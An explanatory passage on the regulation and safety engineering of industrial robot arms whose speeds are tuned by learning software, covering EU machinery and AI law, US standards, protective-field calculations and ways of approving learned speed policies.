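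Two less prominent requirements also apply to faster picking. Designers must pay particular attention to preventing a held piece from falling or being ejected, so safety law covers a parcel that the robot throws. They must also reduce strain on operators, partly by avoiding a work rate that the machine sets. This matters for a person who feeds several cells whose learned speeds keep rising.

Most machines need only the manufacturer's own assessment. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that need third-party assessment. One is safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. This category would include a network that decides how close a person may come to the robot, but would not normally include one that only proposes speeds below a separate safety-rated cap.

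It is less clear whether a network that no longer learns is still "self-evolving", since the term isn't in the regulation's list of definitions. Cristal Standards (2025) argues in a company blog post that it is, because training already produced the complex behaviour that worries regulators. The opposite reading, that a frozen network has stopped evolving, is closer to the term's ordinary meaning. A blog post can't settle the question, so a manufacturer that freezes a network with a safety function should get an answer from an assessment body before building the cell.

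The regulation also requires that the control system be able to keep a log of interventions and safety-software versions for five years after each upload. Self-evolving machines must keep data on software-based safety decisions for one year. These rules don't clearly cover a speed policy outside the safety system, so an operator should also keep a record of that policy's versions and requests.

### When a change makes the operator a manufacturer

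Under the Machinery Regulation, a change to a machine in service is a "substantial modification" if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

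A company that makes such a change, whether physical or digital, takes on the manufacturer's legal duties for the affected machine. It has to repeat the conformity assessment and declare, on its own responsibility, that the machine complies.

Suppose a warehouse raises an arm's speed cap beyond what the manufacturer planned. If a larger field on the existing scanner is enough protection, the change probably isn't substantial, because nobody has to add a device. The change probably is substantial if the larger field requires a second scanner wired into the safety controller. Leaving out that scanner would not avoid the duty, because the definition depends on what the change requires.

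A change that falls short of this definition can still be dangerous. The operator then does not take on a manufacturer's duties, but should repeat the relevant parts of the risk assessment and tests.

### The AI Act and the rules in the United States

Machinery was due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the detailed requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of that overlap when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Only a few provisions of the AI Act still apply directly to AI in machinery.

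The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that how well these work will depend on what the Commission writes. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements apply in full.

The omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. Under its recitals, AI meant solely for "performance optimisation" has no safety function, and most learned speed policies fit that description. But a component still counts if its failure endangers people. There is a good case that a speed policy falls outside the definition when an independent cap also limits the arm's speed, but it probably falls inside when nothing else does.

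The United States has no comparable approval step before a machine enters service. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, so it relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding and on isolating power during maintenance, and on the employer's duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. The national robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, adopts ISO 10218, and its 2025 edition follows the new ISO text. The standard is voluntary, but OSHA can use an industry standard as evidence that employers knew about a hazard.

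A newer American standard for mobile robots, R15.08 Part 2, requires the companies that deploy them to assess each site before installation, according to EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*. The standard could cover an arm on a wheeled base but would not cover one bolted to the floor.

American employers can't pass responsibility to the software. *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026), a guide to AI safety tools from the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns that an employer can't credibly excuse itself by saying the system raised no alert. It also recommends that supervisors and safety professionals keep the final authority to stop work. The guide isn't about robots, but a warehouse that let an arm speed up because its software predicted no problem would be in much the same position.

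### An arm approved for 1.5 m/s

Suppose an integrator has approved an arm for speeds up to 1.5 m/s, and its learner requests 1.8 m/s. With the illustrative values used earlier (a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 m/s², a person walking at 1.6 m/s and an allowance of 0.25 m), the protective field must grow from 2.13 to 2.56 m. A semicircular field would cover 45% more floor.

If someone raised the speed without changing the field, a person who walked in at the worst moment would collide with the arm about 0.6 seconds later, while it was still moving at nearly 0.6 m/s.

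The benefit depends on what the learner changes. A 1.5 m sideways swing with an acceleration of 4.5 m/s² and a top speed of 1.5 m/s takes 1.33 seconds. Raising only the top speed cuts this to 1.23 seconds. Running the whole trajectory 1.2 times as fast cuts it to 1.11 seconds but raises the acceleration to about 6.5 m/s², and the half-kilogram item on the example suction cup starts to slide at about 6 m/s².

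So the engineer might accept the higher top speed and refuse the higher acceleration. At 600 picks an hour, the arm would save 60 seconds an hour. If each protective stop wastes 15 seconds, four extra stops an hour in the larger field would cancel the gain.

### Learning offline and approving each version

The most cautious practice is to train the learner in simulation or on recorded data, freeze the result, and test it before it controls the arm. In the example, engineers treat the learner's new speed as a proposal and keep the arm at 1.5 m/s while they examine it.

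They first measure braking at 1.8 m/s with the heaviest item and the arm fully extended. If the deceleration is 2.2 m/s² instead of 2.5, the field has to reach 2.81 m, not the calculated 2.56. They then test the grip and any permitted contact, update the risk assessment, and record the new settings and checksum. If the larger field would reach into a busy aisle, they can reject the request.

The main advantage is that the cell runs the same software that passed the tests. After an accident, investigators can run that version again. The test results also stay relevant for longer, because the network doesn't change while the cell collects evidence about it.

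Revalidation is slow, however. If the tests stop the cell for eight hours, it loses 4,800 picks. The faster swing gains about 10 picks an hour, so the cell needs 480 hours, or 20 days of continuous work, to recover the loss. If the learner produced a slightly faster version every week, the cell would never recover the picks lost to approvals.

The Fraunhofer researchers found that firms are reluctant to reopen an approved safety concept. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey in which only 32% of German system integrators thought it worthwhile to reassess a working shared cell using data. A frozen policy may therefore stay in place long after the goods and suction cups have changed. An operator can limit this problem by letting the arm slow down without a new approval.

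### Approving a range in advance

An integrator can instead approve a range of speeds and accelerations once and let the system tune itself within that range. Safety-rated functions enforce the limits that protect people. In the example, the arm stays at 1.5 m/s whatever speed the learner outputs, and the software logs that output for the next review.

If the integrator had expected requests for higher speeds, it could have approved 1.8 m/s at the start with an outer and an inner field, as in the earlier two-speed example. The arm would then slow to 1.5 m/s when a person came within 3.03 m and stop when the person came within 2.13 m. Planning this at commissioning costs much less than changing an approved cell.

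This approach keeps most of the value of learning. The arm can move a light box quickly and a heavy one gently, and a wrong choice may make it drop an item but can't make it move faster than the field allows. The approach also has a legal advantage in the EU, where a variation the manufacturer foresaw and planned is not a substantial modification.

The integrator has to test the speed range as though the arm always worked at the top of that range, since optimising for time pushes it there. The integrator also needs tests at intermediate speeds and with several loads, because an arm may vibrate at a speed in the middle of the range or brake worst with a particular combination of load and reach.

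Approved speed ranges also go out of date. If braking weakens from 2.5 to 2.2 m/s², the 2.13 m field is long enough only for speeds up to about 1.38 m/s, so the original upper limit is too high. The approval should state how often technicians must test the brakes and which results lower the limit. It should also list the goods it covers, because a speed range alone does not protect fragile items such as bottles.

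The learner may choose any speed inside the approved range, and a supervisor may lower the upper limit immediately. Only the person responsible for the cell's safety should be able to raise that limit, and only after new measurements. Someone whose bonus depends on throughput shouldn't make that decision alone.

### Letting software adjust the protection

The least restrictive practice lets software change the protective measures themselves. Some of this is already normal in SSM, for example, where a safety-rated system can shorten the separation distance when the arm slows down, using a fixed formula that engineers can check. A learning system would go further and change the formula's assumptions or the size of the field based on experience.

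In the example, the software might allow 1.8 m/s with the smaller, 2.13 m field because nobody has come near the arm for several night shifts. That field is still unsafe at 1.8 m/s, even if people rarely enter it.

Morgan Lewis describes the same error in software that ranks jobs by risk. A model may lower a task's risk rating because the task has a clean history, even though new conditions have made it more dangerous.

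Bajrami and colleagues cite a laboratory method that continuously resized zones and cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a static application of ISO/TS 15066. But the method calculated the zones from the robot's dynamics, so it is better evidence for flexible protection than for learned protection. Bajrami and colleagues expect that adapting fields during operation would require safety-rated perception, which is much harder to build than a camera that only advises engineers.

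Proving that a learned protective function is reliable enough would be harder still. Engineers usually calculate a performance level from component failure rates and circuit design. A neural network can make a dangerous mistake even when every component is working, so this calculation doesn't cover such mistakes.

Showing by testing alone that the rate of dangerous failures is below one per million hours, at 95% confidence, would take about 3 million hours without such a failure. That is more than 340 years for one cell running continuously, or 125 days for 1,000 cells. The count would restart whenever the network changed in a way that might affect its decisions, so a system that kept learning might never reach 3 million hours.

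### Whether AI belongs in the safety function

Michael Bearman, who runs safety at the warehouse-robot company Vecna Robotics, argues in EHS Today that AI should never decide whether a robot stops before it reaches a worker. He accepts AI for navigation and efficiency, but he thinks the protective layer needs fixed logic that engineers can verify and that keeps working when the AI misreads a scene.

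His argument is strong for stopping distances and speed caps, because the inputs are few, the physics is well understood, and a simple calculation is enough. Using a network instead would add a way to fail and bring little benefit.

It is weaker where fixed logic can't recognise the hazard. Bearman describes a 2018 accident at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey, where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent during normal operation. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. He uses the case to argue for assessing each site in advance. But a system that checked only speed and distance would not have identified the can as dangerous, whereas image-recognition software might have.

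Others object that rigid protection reduces output and tempts people to bypass it. In the survey of German integrators, 75% said that safety standards limit the performance of shared cells. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes guidance on preventing people from bypassing safeguards at manual loading stations, so its drafters evidently considered this a practical problem. The Machinery Regulation also requires designers to plan for misuse that results from predictable human behaviour.

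This is a good reason to avoid fields that stop the arm whenever someone walks past, but it doesn't follow that a network should control the field. The survey records integrators' opinions and doesn't measure how often workers disable protection. An operator can also reduce unnecessary stops with a better layout, a field that suits the traffic, or a range with two speeds.

AI can still add protection if it is allowed only to tighten the limits. In the example, software that recognises a glass bottle or an aerosol can could lower the arm's maximum speed from 1.5 to 1.0 m/s, while the safety-rated cap stays at 1.5. If the software misses one of these items, the arm still moves no faster than the integrator approved, and if it mistakes a box of socks for glass, the pick takes longer.

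The software should slow the arm gradually, and it has to be right most of the time, because someone will eventually switch it off if it often slows the arm unnecessarily.
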